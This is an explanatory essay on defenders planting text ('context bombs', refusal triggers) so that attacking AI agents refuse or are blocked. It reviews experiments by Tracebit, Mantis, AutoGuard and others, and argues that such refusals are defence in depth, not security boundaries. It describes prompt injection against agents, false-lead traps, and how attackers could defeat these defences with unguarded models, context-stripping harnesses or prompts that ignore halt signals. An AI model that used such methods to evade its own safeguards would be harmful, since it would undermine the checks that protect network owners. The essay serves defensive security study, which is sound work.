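# Why an AI model's safety refusal is not a security boundary

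## How planted text can stop an attacking AI agent

A refusal trigger is text that a defender plants in a computer system to make an attacking AI agent stop when it reads it. Developers train commercial language models to decline certain requests, and the companies that serve the models often screen inputs and outputs. If an intruder's tools use such a model, alarming text placed where the intruder is likely to look can set off a refusal or the screening. Researchers described the technique in 2025, and the security company Tracebit called one form of it a "context bomb" in July 2026.

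In controlled tests, planted text often stops an attack. But it works only under four conditions that the defender can't control once the text is in place: the agent reads the text, the text reaches the model intact, the model or its provider reacts to it, and no human attacker continues where the agent stopped.

### One attack, step by step

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading their output. The model itself only produces text. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes it as a completion machine that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) t₁ to tₙ, computes a probability P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ) for the next token, adds one token to the sequence and repeats. To attack anything, the model needs other software, called the harness, to run the commands it writes and return the results. The harness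 also assembles the model's input and decides what happens after each reply.

A model's context is all the text it has when it produces its next output: the standing instructions, the task, its own earlier replies, and the output of the commands it has run. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a study of the models inside agents, explains that the context matters so much because each call to the model is stateless. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend everything relevant each time.

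Canaries, which are older than AI agents, are decoy resources, such as fake passwords, that raise an alert when somebody reads them. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of decoy credentials, explains that a resource with no production purpose has no legitimate visitors, so any contact with it is suspect. But a canary only warns the defender, and the warning may leave little time to stop a fast attacker. In *Context bombs*, Tracebit's announcement of the planted-text method, Cox (2026) reports that in the company's earlier tests the strongest models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that canaries gave the defender a head start of about eight minutes.

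Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes an experiment in which the canary also carries a refusal trigger. The researchers used an imitation company account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with about 300 resources and ten attack paths left open on purpose. They told the agent to act as a red teamer (a tester who plays the intruder), explore fully, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. They gave it the access keys of a low-privileged identity, roughly what a real intruder holds after stealing one employee's credentials.

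The illustrated run used DeepSeek V4 Pro in a harness named OpenCode. The model first wrote a command to list the entries in Secrets Manager, the AWS store for passwords and keys. The harness ran the command and returned 21 names. The model then requested the value of one of them, which was the canary. This raised an alert, as any read of a Tracebit canary does. The harness added the planted text to a context of about 41,000 tokens and sent it all back for the next step. It received an error about risky content instead of the next command, and the run ended.

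The agent had stopped issuing commands, but nothing in the account had changed. The stolen keys still worked and the other secrets were as readable as before, so Tracebit tells defenders that they would still want to investigate and contain the intruder.

The agent tends to stay stopped because the harness normally sends the accumulated context, including the planted text, with every call. Andy Smith, Tracebit's chief executive, told Wired that agents with the text in their context "are going to keep refusing", and The Indian Express' *What is context bombing* repeats the quote. This holds only while the harness keeps the text in context, and the attacker could choose a harness that removes it.

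The planted text is usually unrelated to hacking. Tracebit used text about dangerous biology and, for Chinese models, politically sensitive subjects. It largely avoided cyber topics, reasoning that an agent that has reached the decoy has already shown it is willing to do cyber work. A model whose operator says the break-in is an authorised test may go along with it but still refuse to engage with a topic that such a test wouldn't justify.

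### The model's refusal and the provider's filter

A safety reaction is any refusal or halt over content that the model or its provider treats as unsafe. Either one can trigger the reaction, and in both cases the defender sees the agent's activity stop.

After a model has learned to predict text in general, its developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. One result is that the model becomes likely to refuse after certain kinds of content. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other output, and no separate component decides when to refuse. Because the model computes its output from the whole context, a refusal can depend on anything else in that context, including the task, how the operator framed it, and how much other text surrounds the trigger.

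A provider filter is a separate check that the company serving the model runs on input, output or both, and it can block a request before the model produces any text. The harness then typically gets an error instead of a reply. The DeepSeek run looks like an example, since the message reads like a service error and not like a model's prose. Tracebit places the safety mechanisms "in the model" in its caption, but refers more carefully to the "model or model provider" in its general description. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also name both sources, ethical training in open models such as Llama and safeguards in services such as ChatGPT, and treat them as one weakness for the defender to exploit.

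How far a defender can rely on planted text to stop an agent depends partly on whether the agent is stopped by a trained refusal or a filter. A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so it is present on any computer that runs the model with those weights. A filter stays with the company that operates it, so the same model on another company's servers may have a different filter or none.

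A refusal or an error doesn't stop an attack by itself, because the harness can either end the run or try again. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tests planted text against agents that browse the web, and counts a refusal as a halt only if it persists through a loop of up to three retries and the agent makes no further progress on the task afterward.

### Instructions, false leads and refusals

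Refusal triggers belong to a larger set of defences that plant text for an AI attacker to read. Much of the press coverage calls all of these defences prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. Somebody can type the instruction into the model's input (direct injection) or leave it in a web page, file or database that the model will read later (indirect injection). Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions and that the problem may never have a proper fix.

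A defender can use this weakness directly by planting text that tells the agent to stop its attack or run a program the defender has chosen. This works only if the model obeys text from a stranger. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist the first generation of these defensive injections.

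False leads can work even on an agent that ignores planted instructions, because the agent takes what it finds for facts about the system. A defender can write in a log that somebody has already patched every known hole, or write in each of three files that the password is in the next. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT, which uses a language model for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), access to a file server where one enticingly named directory held 250 more, nested one inside another. In 20 trials, the agent consistently followed them to the bottom. In a second experiment, the researchers lured it into listing more than 2,000 writable files. Every later step of the attack then took about 60 times as long, because the list stayed in the agent's history.

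A refusal trigger works if the model or the filter classes the planted text as unsafe, even if the agent neither follows nor believes it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues therefore list triggering safeguards as a separate technique. Of their 15 techniques, they mark only one, planting new instructions, as requiring prompt injection.

People combine these methods. Tracebit found that in realistic environments, a sensitive topic in many cases worked better when the researchers worded it as a prompt injection. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already seen the same for refusal triggers, but the injection wording made most of their other techniques less successful, often because the model or the service recognised an attempt at manipulation.

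The two methods may not last equally long. As models get better at ignoring orders in the material they read, they become harder to redirect. It is less clear that they also become harder to stop with a refusal trigger, because stricter safety training would make refusals easier to trigger. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect any model with safeguards to remain open to this kind of triggering, because safeguards respond to predictable cues. This is their argument rather than a measured result, and it covers only attackers whose models have safeguards.

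### From Mantis to context bombs

Defenders began planting text against AI attackers in late 2024, starting with prompt injections. *Say Shibboleth* credits three groups with this early work. Reworr and Volkov put injections into a honeypot, a decoy system open to the internet, to make AI attackers reveal themselves. Heckel and Weller showed that defensive injections disrupt the workflow of attacking agents. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented Mantis, the most elaborate of the three systems, in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* in October 2024.

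Their notation shows how narrow the defender's lever is. An agent **A** with an objective *obj* takes the environment from one state to the next by an action:

**A**(*obj*, *env*ₜ, *t*) → *env*ₜ₊₁

The defender can change what the agent sees, but not the agent or its objective. Mantis therefore replaces only *env*ₜ, the environment the agent observes at step *t*, with Mantis(*env*ₜ).

Mantis runs fake services that look easy to break into, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. It withholds the planted text until the visitor has exploited the decoy, partly because the visitor's intent is then fairly clear and partly because Pasquini and colleagues found agents easier to steer once they had made some progress. A human looking at the same response would not see the text. Mantis does not depend on the model refusing, because the text instead gives the agent instructions that either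 send it into an endless loop of pointless actions or get it to open a connection through which the defender can take over the attacker's machine. Pasquini and colleagues report more than 95% effectiveness against agents that used OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time. *Say Shibboleth* objects that compromising the attacker's computer amounts to hacking back, so the defence is not generally applicable.

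The refusal trigger is one of the 15 techniques in the paper that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They model the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to its move before the other acts. The defender plants texts throughout the network, and then the agent explores it. They also assume that no human steps in when the agent gets stuck, since that would take away the speed that makes an agent worth using.

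Their examples of text that triggers a refusal include a dangerous question in the greeting a server shows at login. A subtler example is an office note forbidding penetration testing on the machine, which led the model to call off the attack because it lacked authorisation. The defender does not know which model the attacker uses or what safeguards it has, but the authors argue that planting the text in advance is free.

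Their headline result, that the defence protected all 11 practice machines, does not show how well this technique works on its own. The researchers attacked each machine with PentestGPT running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, three times with the defence and three times without. Each defended machine contained ten planted texts, drawn at random from the best-performing combinations of technique and location. When the researchers explain why the agent failed, they mostly discuss fake vulnerabilities, credentials and web directories. The agent never broke into four of the 11 machines even without the defence.

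AutoGuard followed in November 2025. Lee, Kim and Park hide its text in the code of a web page, where a browsing agent will read it but a human visitor won't see it. In the current version of the paper, an algorithm learns the text by trying candidates on a set of models, none of which appears in the final test. The text is meant to lead the agent's model to judge for itself that its task is illegitimate, which Lee and colleagues contrast with injecting a command to halt. They found that AutoGuard's success depended strongly on the model.

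Tracebit published its context bombs in July 2026. Cox concedes that "threat actors got here first", because malware authors had already planted such strings against AI tools that analyse malicious code. But Tracebit says that, as far as it knows, nobody had previously placed context bombs defensively, directly in the path of an attack.

The claim does not hold as worded. AutoGuard is eight months older than Tracebit's paper and also puts text meant to provoke a safety reaction where a malicious agent will read it. AutoGuard is arguably a weaker counterexample, because it guards web pages rather than a network under attack and its paper has since been rewritten around a benchmark with 2026 models. Neither objection applies to *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, which is eleven months older than Tracebit's paper and describes refusal triggers in login greetings and files on the machines that an agent is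 trying to break into.

Claims to be first have generally fared badly in this field. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues believed they were the first to use exploits against language models as a defence, but Mantis had come out in October 2024, the same month that the three of them posted a preprint on the subject, *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (2024).

Tracebit's contribution is narrower. It put the trigger inside a canary, so that a single read raises the alarm and may also end the run. It then tested the combination on much stronger models in long attacks on a cloud account, where the share of runs that reached full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. Tracebit calls this evidence the more interesting part of its work, which seems right.

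The meaning of "context bomb" has since shifted. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) uses it for nine deceptive traps, including a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys and a slow recovery service that keeps the agent waiting. Most of these are false leads in the older sense. The study excludes refusals and provider blocks from its results, so its figures measure deception and don't show whether a refusal trigger works.

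## What a security boundary requires, and why a refusal falls short

A security boundary separates parties with different rights and holds no matter what the less trusted party does. On a shared computer, for example, it keeps one user out of another user's files whatever programs the first user writes. In tests, planted text often keeps intruders from getting what they want, but it works only if the intruder's own software behaves in a certain way, and the intruder can change that software.

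### The reference monitor

The classic requirements for such a separation come from a US Air Force study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Most of its existing machines served people who all held the same clearance, so it mainly had to keep outsiders away. Anderson assumed a harder opponent, a "malicious user" who has legitimate access and may run their own programs. Keeping outsiders away doesn't stop such a user, so the protection has to be in whatever controls the running of programs.

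Anderson's proposal was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user behind that program may do. The list amounts to a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted actions, such as read or write, in the cells. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

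1. The system always invokes it. If some programs can run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. It is tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS ran with the memory check suspended, which broke the first requirement. Even if GCOS itself is counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. As evidence that GCOS could be tampered with, Anderson simply noted that several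 penetration exercises against it had succeeded.

### A refusal trigger against the three requirements

In the DeepSeek run described earlier, AWS checked each of the agent's commands against the permissions of the stolen keys, and the agent couldn't list or read a secret without passing that check. The planted text sat in one of 21 secrets and would have had no effect on an agent that opened only some of the other 20. Tracebit notes that an agent might still complete one or two of the less damaging actions, depending on where it looked first. The most serious attacks nearly always led the agents to the planted text, but only because of how those agents explored, since nothing in the account forced them to read it.

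Tampering is a bigger problem. The intruder may well be unable to edit the decoy secret, but that text is only one part of the mechanism. The intruder chose the other parts, which are a language model, a harness and perhaps a provider's filter. In the computers that Anderson recommended, a program normally cannot access the records that define its own rights. With a trained refusal, the defender relies on the model to restrain itself, even though the attacker operates it.

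In its published criteria for fixing security flaws in Windows, Microsoft doesn't count the separation between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, as a security boundary. Its reason is that administrators control the device and can switch off its security features. An attacker has much the same control over their own AI agent.

A large language model is far larger than a security boundary should be. It has billions of learned numbers and no separate refusal mechanism that people could test on its own. Researchers can try many inputs and count the refusals, but they can't tell from this how the model will respond to the inputs they didn't try, and the defender doesn't know which model to sample.

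The model also has no internal boundary that a defender could use. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains this by comparing language models with databases. In SQL injection, an intruder types a database command into a field meant for data. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine always treat the field's contents as data. A language model has no equivalent because it handles its whole context as one sequence of tokens.

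David C therefore advises developers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He is writing for people who want to protect their own AI systems from planted text. A defender who uses a refusal trigger is the one planting the text, and needs it to change what the attacker's agent does after fetching it. This is possible because the attacker's model has no security boundary between fetched text and instructions, but for the same reason nothing guarantees that the model will refuse.

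### Boundaries and defence in depth

Microsoft distinguishes security boundaries from defence-in-depth features, a distinction that suits refusal triggers well. It defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, and it lists ten for Windows, including those between users and between virtual machines. Defence-in-depth features add protection but may have "by design limitations" that stop them from fully countering a threat.

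One such feature is address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where the parts of a program sit in memory so that an attacker can't predict the layout. It is useful, but Microsoft doesn't commit to patching the ways around it. Under its criteria, Microsoft intends to issue security updates for reported flaws in every security boundary, but not for flaws in any defence-in-depth feature.

A refusal trigger is a defence-in-depth feature. Tracebit claims no more than this, saying the technique "will not completely stop AI attackers". But Microsoft can tolerate a bypass of such a feature only because the attacker must also break a boundary or use another technique, such as tricking a person. A defender who plants text in a badly configured network has no such further protection. In Tracebit's imitation account, an agent that got past the text could continue along one of the ten open attack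 paths.

### Five conditions and their product

Planted text stops an attack only if all of the following are true:

1. An AI agent is carrying out the attack.
2. The agent reads the planted text.
3. The text reaches the model intact.
4. The model or its provider reacts to it.
5. The reaction ends the operation and not just one reply.

The second and third conditions are separate because a harness can fetch a file without passing all of it to the model. The fifth condition fails if the harness retries and gets further, or if a person takes over from the agent.

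Write A for an attack by an AI agent, R for reading, D for intact delivery to the model, S for a safety reaction and E for the end of the operation. The probability that the text stops a given attack is then

P(stop) = P(A) × P(R | A) × P(D | A, R) × P(S | A, R, D) × P(E | A, R, D, S)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor after the first is the probability of one step when all the earlier steps have happened. This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact even when the steps aren't independent. All the factors must describe the same population of attacks, so the result wouldn't mean much if someone multiplied a reading rate from one set of agents by a refusal rate from another.

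Published tests cover only parts of the product. Lee and colleagues split it into delivery, which covers the second and third conditions, and compliance, which is whether the agent halts once it has the text. They measured only compliance. They inserted the text into the second web page of every run, so every agent that had not already refused the task received it. They therefore call their rates an upper bound on the defence's success in practice, and say the next step is to measure the product of delivery and compliance.

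In Tracebit's experiment, the agents had to find the text themselves, so the results combine more of the factors. But an AI agent carried out every attack, which sets P(A) to 1, and there was no human attacker to continue the attack when a run halted.

The product shrinks quickly. Suppose, for example, that each of the last four conditions holds with probability 0.9 once the earlier ones have. The text then stops 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of attacks by AI agents. If AI agents carry out half of all attacks, the text stops only about 33% of the total, even though no single step is unreliable.

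An AI attacker that can start again after each halt is more likely to get through. If every attempt independently has the same 0.66 chance of ending in a halt, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.66³, or about 0.71. This assumes that the defender does nothing between attempts. A defender who acts on the canary's alert and cancels the stolen keys after the first attempt is much safer, but that added safety comes from cancelling the keys, not from the halt.

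### Average-case and worst-case protection

The figure of 0.66 measures average-case protection, the share of attacks that a defence stops across some mix of attackers. Worst-case protection is the share it stops against the attacker best able to defeat it. If 95 out of 100 attackers use agents that always stop and the other five use agents that never do, the average is 95% and the worst case is zero.

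A security boundary is a claim about the worst case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that formal definitions of security normally cover all possible attackers within some limit, such as computing power. The paper also follows the convention of assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

Tests against a fixed set of attackers can't establish this kind of claim. Anderson made the point about "tiger teams", groups who test a system by trying to break into it. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but if it fails, the system's security is still unknown, because a more skilled team might have succeeded.

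For language models, the gap between the two kinds of protection can be very large. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. All 12 protect a model from manipulation and none is a refusal trigger, so the 90% figure can't be applied to refusals, but it suggests caution about any good result against attackers who had not adapted. Tracebit's agents had not adapted, because the researchers didn't tell them about the planted text.

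An adaptive attacker, who knows about a defence and changes methods to defeat it, doesn't have to overcome all five conditions. Suppose the attacker lowers one of the four factors in the invented example from 0.9 to 0.05. The text now stops less than 4% of that attacker's attempts. Even if the defender made the other three factors perfect, the rate would rise only to 5%, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor.

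The order of moves in Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' game also helps the attacker, who moves second and can respond to whatever the defender has put in place. Tracebit has published its strings on GitHub for other defenders to use, and attackers can read them there too.

### Who does the enforcing

The attacker can lower a factor because they choose the model, prompt, harness and provider. The defender chooses the text and where to put it, but every later step needed for that text to cause a halt runs on computers that belong to the attacker or to a company the attacker picked.

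Tracebit ran into the same limit before it tried refusal triggers. In its earlier tests, agents were less likely to reach the worst outcomes if their instructions warned them about possible deception. Tracebit couldn't use this as a defence because "we don't write the prompts an attacker gives their agent". The company doesn't apply this remark to context bombs, but it is equally true of them. A prompt can also make planted text less effective. When Lee and colleagues instructed an agent to disregard halt signals in web pages, the same planted text immediately halted Grok 4.3 31% of the time, down from 71%.

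The attacker's choice of model matters at least as much. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) observes that defensive prompt injection works only against agents with guardrails. He expects more attackers to use models without guardrails as locally run models spread.

Software developers know a similar problem. *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes a server that relies on the client to run a mechanism meant to protect the server. An online shop has this weakness if it lets the customer's browser calculate the price and charges whatever the browser sends back, because the customer controls the browser and can change the price. A defender who relies on a refusal trigger is in a somewhat worse position than the shop, which at least wrote the code that runs in the browser.

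Unlike a refusal, the canary's alert comes from the defender's side, so once the agent has read the secret, the attacker's choice of model doesn't affect the alert. An alert isn't a boundary either, because it doesn't go off if the agent never touches the decoy.

### Real boundaries also fail

One could argue that a refusal trigger differs from a security boundary only in degree, because every control fails sometimes. Microsoft's monthly Windows security updates include fixes for flaws in its official boundaries. In 1972, Anderson knew of no tiger team, a group that tests a system's security by attacking it, that had failed to break in.

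A security boundary and a refusal fail for different reasons. To cross the kernel boundary in Windows, an attacker has to find a defect, a place where the system doesn't do what Microsoft says it does. If the defect is serious enough, Microsoft intends to repair it, and the attack should then stop working on every updated machine. An attacker's agent that reads text planted to trigger a refusal and carries on may have no defect. If its operator chose a model that doesn't react to such text, the model and harness both worked as intended. The defender then has no bug to report, and can't install an update on the attacker's computer.

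The objection is right that boundaries leave a lot uncovered. Anderson's design assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, so a reference monitor gives a thief with stolen keys everything the keys allow. Tracebit's imitation account had this problem. AWS enforced the permissions as the researchers had set them, yet more than half of the runs without a decoy ended with full administrator access. Planted text can act against an intruder whose every command is authorised, so it is worth using alongside tighter permissions.

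### The provider's filter

Provider filters are harder to dismiss because they come fairly close to meeting Anderson's first two requirements. An attacker who rents a hosted model can't edit the provider's filter, and the provider can run it on every request.

But the filter protects the provider's service by enforcing the provider's rules about what customers may do with the model. The owner of an unrelated network who plants text for customers' agents to find benefits only when that text happens to fall under those rules. Microsoft tells its customers what each Windows security boundary should achieve and which failures it intends to fix. A company that serves a language model has made no such commitment to these network owners. It can relax the filter without telling them, perhaps because the filter was interrupting too much legitimate work.

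A model's developer can also exempt particular customers. Anthropic exempted Tracebit from its cyber safeguards for legitimate research, but only for Opus models used in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Opus 4.8 still stopped when it read the planted text about biology. Even so, Anthropic decided who got the exception and on what terms, without involving the owners of the networks that such an agent might enter.

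Providers could in principle accept a duty of this kind. Lee and colleagues call planted text a stopgap for the lack of an authenticated channel through which a website could state limits that AI agents must honour. A provider that signed up to such a channel would have a duty to the website to honour those limits, but an attacker could still use a provider that had not signed up, or run a model on their own hardware.

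## What the tests of planted text measured

Most numbers people quote for refusal triggers come from two experiments. In July 2026, Tracebit planted one text in a cloud account and recorded how far attacking agents got. In a preprint revised in February 2026, Lee and colleagues tested AutoGuard, their text for web pages, and recorded how often browsing agents refused and how often they finished the harmful task. In both experiments, the text made a difference far too large to be luck. It is much less clear how often an attacker would still get through, or how much of the effect comes from refusals.

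### Tracebit's cloud account

To find texts worth testing, Tracebit built a fuzzer, a program that tries many inputs automatically, and used it to run an agent in a small simulated AWS environment. The agent had routine maintenance jobs that would lead it to a candidate text. Tracebit discarded most of the candidates. Texts that stop a model when they make up nearly the whole prompt mostly fail in the middle of an attack, when the context already holds tens of thousands of tokens. Tracebit then moved the best candidates to the full imitation account.

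There the researchers compared an account with no decoys to an otherwise identical account with a single decoy secret that held the planted text. The agents got no warning in either condition. The researchers scored 152 runs in total across five models: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

The researchers counted how many of the ten attack paths each agent completed. The paths vary a lot in seriousness. One only requires the agent to take on a read-only audit role and list what the account contains, while another has it give administrator rights to a role it controls. They also placed each run in one of five tiers, from useful reconnaissance at the bottom to administrator access plus a lasting foothold at the top.

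| Outcome, averaged over the five models | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack path completed | 91% | 15% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Opus 4.8 became administrator in 93% of runs without the planted text and in none with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed at least one path in 90% of runs without the text and in none with it, and Help Net Security reports that its rate of full compromise fell from 60% to zero. The Chinese models still succeeded in some runs with the text. GLM 5.2 became administrator in 6% of runs, down from 64%. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed at least one path in 13%, down from 100%, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22%, down from 80%.

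Tracebit concludes from this that the strongest agents "fall the hardest". Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and they differed in other ways besides strength. The two strongest were also the only Western models, and Tracebit stopped them with text on a different topic from the text it used on the others. Opus 4.8 also ran in a different harness from the other four.

Every run that completed an attack path in the account with the decoy also triggered the canary's alert, so the agent had read the planted text at some point. The defence therefore failed only when the agent completed a path before reaching the text or carried on after reading it.

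### What 152 runs can establish

An even split of 152 runs over five models and two conditions would give about 15 runs per group, but the real split was somewhat uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates of 90% and 60% without the text are possible with 10 or 20 runs but not 15, while Opus 4.8's 93% requires at least 14.

With groups this small, a result of zero leaves a lot of room. If an agent really gets through with probability p, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

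p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 runs, the limit is about 18%, so Opus 4.8's result of zero is compatible with a model that becomes administrator nearly one time in five. The limit is about 26% for 10 runs and 14% for 20.

The same small groups are enough to show that the planted text made a difference. Suppose 14 of 15 Opus runs succeeded without the text and none of 15 succeeded with it. If the text had no effect, the chance that all 14 successes would fall in the group without it is about one in ten million. The test is therefore strong evidence of a large effect, but it doesn't establish precisely how much risk remains. The 1% rate for full compromise is similarly uncertain, because it represents a single run if about half of the 152 runs had the text.

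Tracebit also dropped runs that failed for unrelated reasons, such as a context that exceeded the model's limit or a model that was unavailable. This is normal practice, but it needs care here because a provider filter can look like a service fault, as the DeepSeek error did. If the researchers mistook a halt for an outage and dropped the run, the planted text would look less effective than it is. Counting a real outage as a halt would make it look more effective.

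### What else differed between the two accounts

A better experiment would have included an account with a harmless decoy. Without one, the comparison can't separate the effect of the decoy's presence from the effect of the text inside it. An agent might, for example, recognise a decoy and become more cautious.

Tracebit's later experiment on deceptive traps partly fills this gap. Its baseline account contained ordinary canaries, and Tracebit reports that agents still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. The two experiments don't match exactly, because the later one used different models and objectives and excluded refusals. Still, an ordinary decoy seems unlikely to explain a fall from 91% to 15%.

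The wording of the text is harder to rule out as the reason agents stopped. Where Tracebit worded the sensitive topic as a prompt injection, such as an urgent note to an AI reader, an agent told to be stealthy could have stopped because it took the note as a sign of a trap. That would fit Tracebit's earlier finding that warnings of deception hold agents back. The October experiment also supports this explanation. It used a fake report that labelled real targets as canaries and didn't rely on a refusal trigger. For four of the models, the report cut the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40.

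Researchers could separate these explanations by planting the same wording around an innocent topic. Tracebit's July scores can't separate them because they measure what the agents achieved, not whether the agents refused. The cause affects how long the defence will last, although a defender who only wants to stop the attack today may not care about it.

Choosing texts by their results, then publishing those same results, also overstates how well the texts work. If 64 texts each stop an agent half the time and each gets five trials, about two will stop it all five times by luck. Tracebit did much of its screening in a separate, smaller environment, which helps avoid this problem. But it also says that the texts it released are the ones that "still worked" in the full account. If the runs that decided which texts to keep are among the 152, the published rates somewhat overstate the texts'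 effect. This kind of luck couldn't produce a fall from 93% to zero, but it could matter for the smaller remaining rates.

Tracebit also has a commercial interest in the result. Smith (2026), in *New Features*, announced canaries with planted text as a product on 17 July, four days after the company published its findings. In an August help page, *How do I stop or slow down an AI attacker that's already* (2026), Tracebit claims that nothing external blocks the agent and that the model stops itself. The company's own DeepSeek example, which ended in what looks like a provider's error, doesn't fit that description. On the same page, Tracebit concedes that the planted text is the part of the canary that "can decay" once attackers anticipate it. All this is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

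### How AutoGuard's text came about

The February version of AutoGuard covers three agent tasks on websites that the researchers built with invented content. The tasks were to collect names, email addresses and phone numbers from a university site, write divisive comments on political news, and find security weaknesses in an online shop. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast.

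They disguised the harmful requests in ten ways, for instance as role-play, a research experiment or a translation job. They wrote the first prompts by hand and had Grok 4 elaborate on them. After trials on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they tested the planted text only against prompts that had got past a model's refusals.

Lee and colleagues generated the defensive text in two stages. In the first, a language model wrote a candidate, an agent attempted a harmful task with the candidate in view, and another model judged the outcome. If the agent refused and didn't reach its goal, the candidate entered a library. If not, the first model revised it. This continued until the library held 100 texts.

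The second stage was a contest between those 100 texts, run by a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. Each text i has a weight wᵢ, and the algorithm picks it with probability Pᵢ, its share of the total weight. In each of 500 rounds, it tested the chosen text in ten runs, one for each kind of disguise, using each of the five models twice. The text's reward for the round was

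r = (1/10) Σⱼ sⱼ (1 + 0.1 Mⱼ + 0.1 Kⱼ)

Here sⱼ is 1 if the defence worked in run j and 0 if it didn't. Mⱼ is the share of past runs in which the defence had failed against that model, and Kⱼ is the same share for that kind of disguise. A success in a difficult case thus counts for up to 20% more. The algorithm then updated the weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(−η (1 − r) / (Pᵢ + γ))

A low reward shrinks the weight, so the algorithm picks that text less often. Dividing by Pᵢ compensates for the few trials that unlikely texts get. The constant η controls how fast the algorithm learns, and γ keeps the correction from becoming extreme. After the last round, the researchers took the text with the highest average reward.

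| Task, averaged over the five models | Attack success, no text | Attack success, AutoGuard | Refusals, no text | Refusals, AutoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal data | 76% | 2% | 14% | 91% |
| Writing divisive comments | 82% | 25% | 12% | 73% |
| Scanning a site for weaknesses | 76% | 1% | 14% | 78% |
| All three | 78% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 80.9% |

Two handwritten alternatives did much worse. A prompt injection left attack success at about 73% on average, and a warning notice left it at about 71%.

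The overall 9.1% is the mean success rate across 15 combinations of model and task. Six had a success rate of zero, while GPT-5.1 still wrote divisive comments in 56% of runs. Nearly all the remaining success came from the divisive comments task. The pattern was similar with a different browsing agent, Browseruse. The planted text cut its success at collecting personal data from 94% to zero, but reduced its success at writing divisive comments only from 88% to 48%.

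These results are weak evidence of how the planted text would work against unfamiliar attackers, because the search and the test used the same five models and the same ten kinds of disguise. The text for the personal-data task contains a clause that rejects all ten kinds of excuse, so the test doesn't show how it would do against an eleventh. Small changes to the text can also matter a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals in the scanning task fell from 97% to 46% when the researchers reworded the text.

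In the main test, as in Tracebit's, the attacker didn't know about the defence. Lee and colleagues added smaller tests in which the attacker filtered web pages or used a modified model, but the 9.1% applies to attackers who did neither.

### Refusing and being stopped

The refusal rate is the share of runs in which the agent declines to go on, and the attack success rate is the share in which it reaches the harmful goal. The two need not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail without refusing. With AutoGuard's text in place, GPT-5.1's attack success rate in the scanning task fell from 46% to zero, but it refused in only 37% of runs. In the other 63%, it neither refused nor reached the goal.

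The defence failed most of the time if judged only by refusals, but was perfect if judged only by attack success. Both results are harder to interpret because about half of GPT-5.1's runs ended with neither a refusal nor a success even without the text. When the researchers disguised the request as a program to execute, the agent succeeded in 20% of runs without the text. With the text, it neither succeeded nor refused in any run.

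Lee and colleagues point out that planted text also acts as noise, and may disrupt an agent's planning or tool use without making it halt. If the agent fails as a result, the website is protected in that run, but the mechanism is different from a refusal, and a better harness might overcome the disruption.

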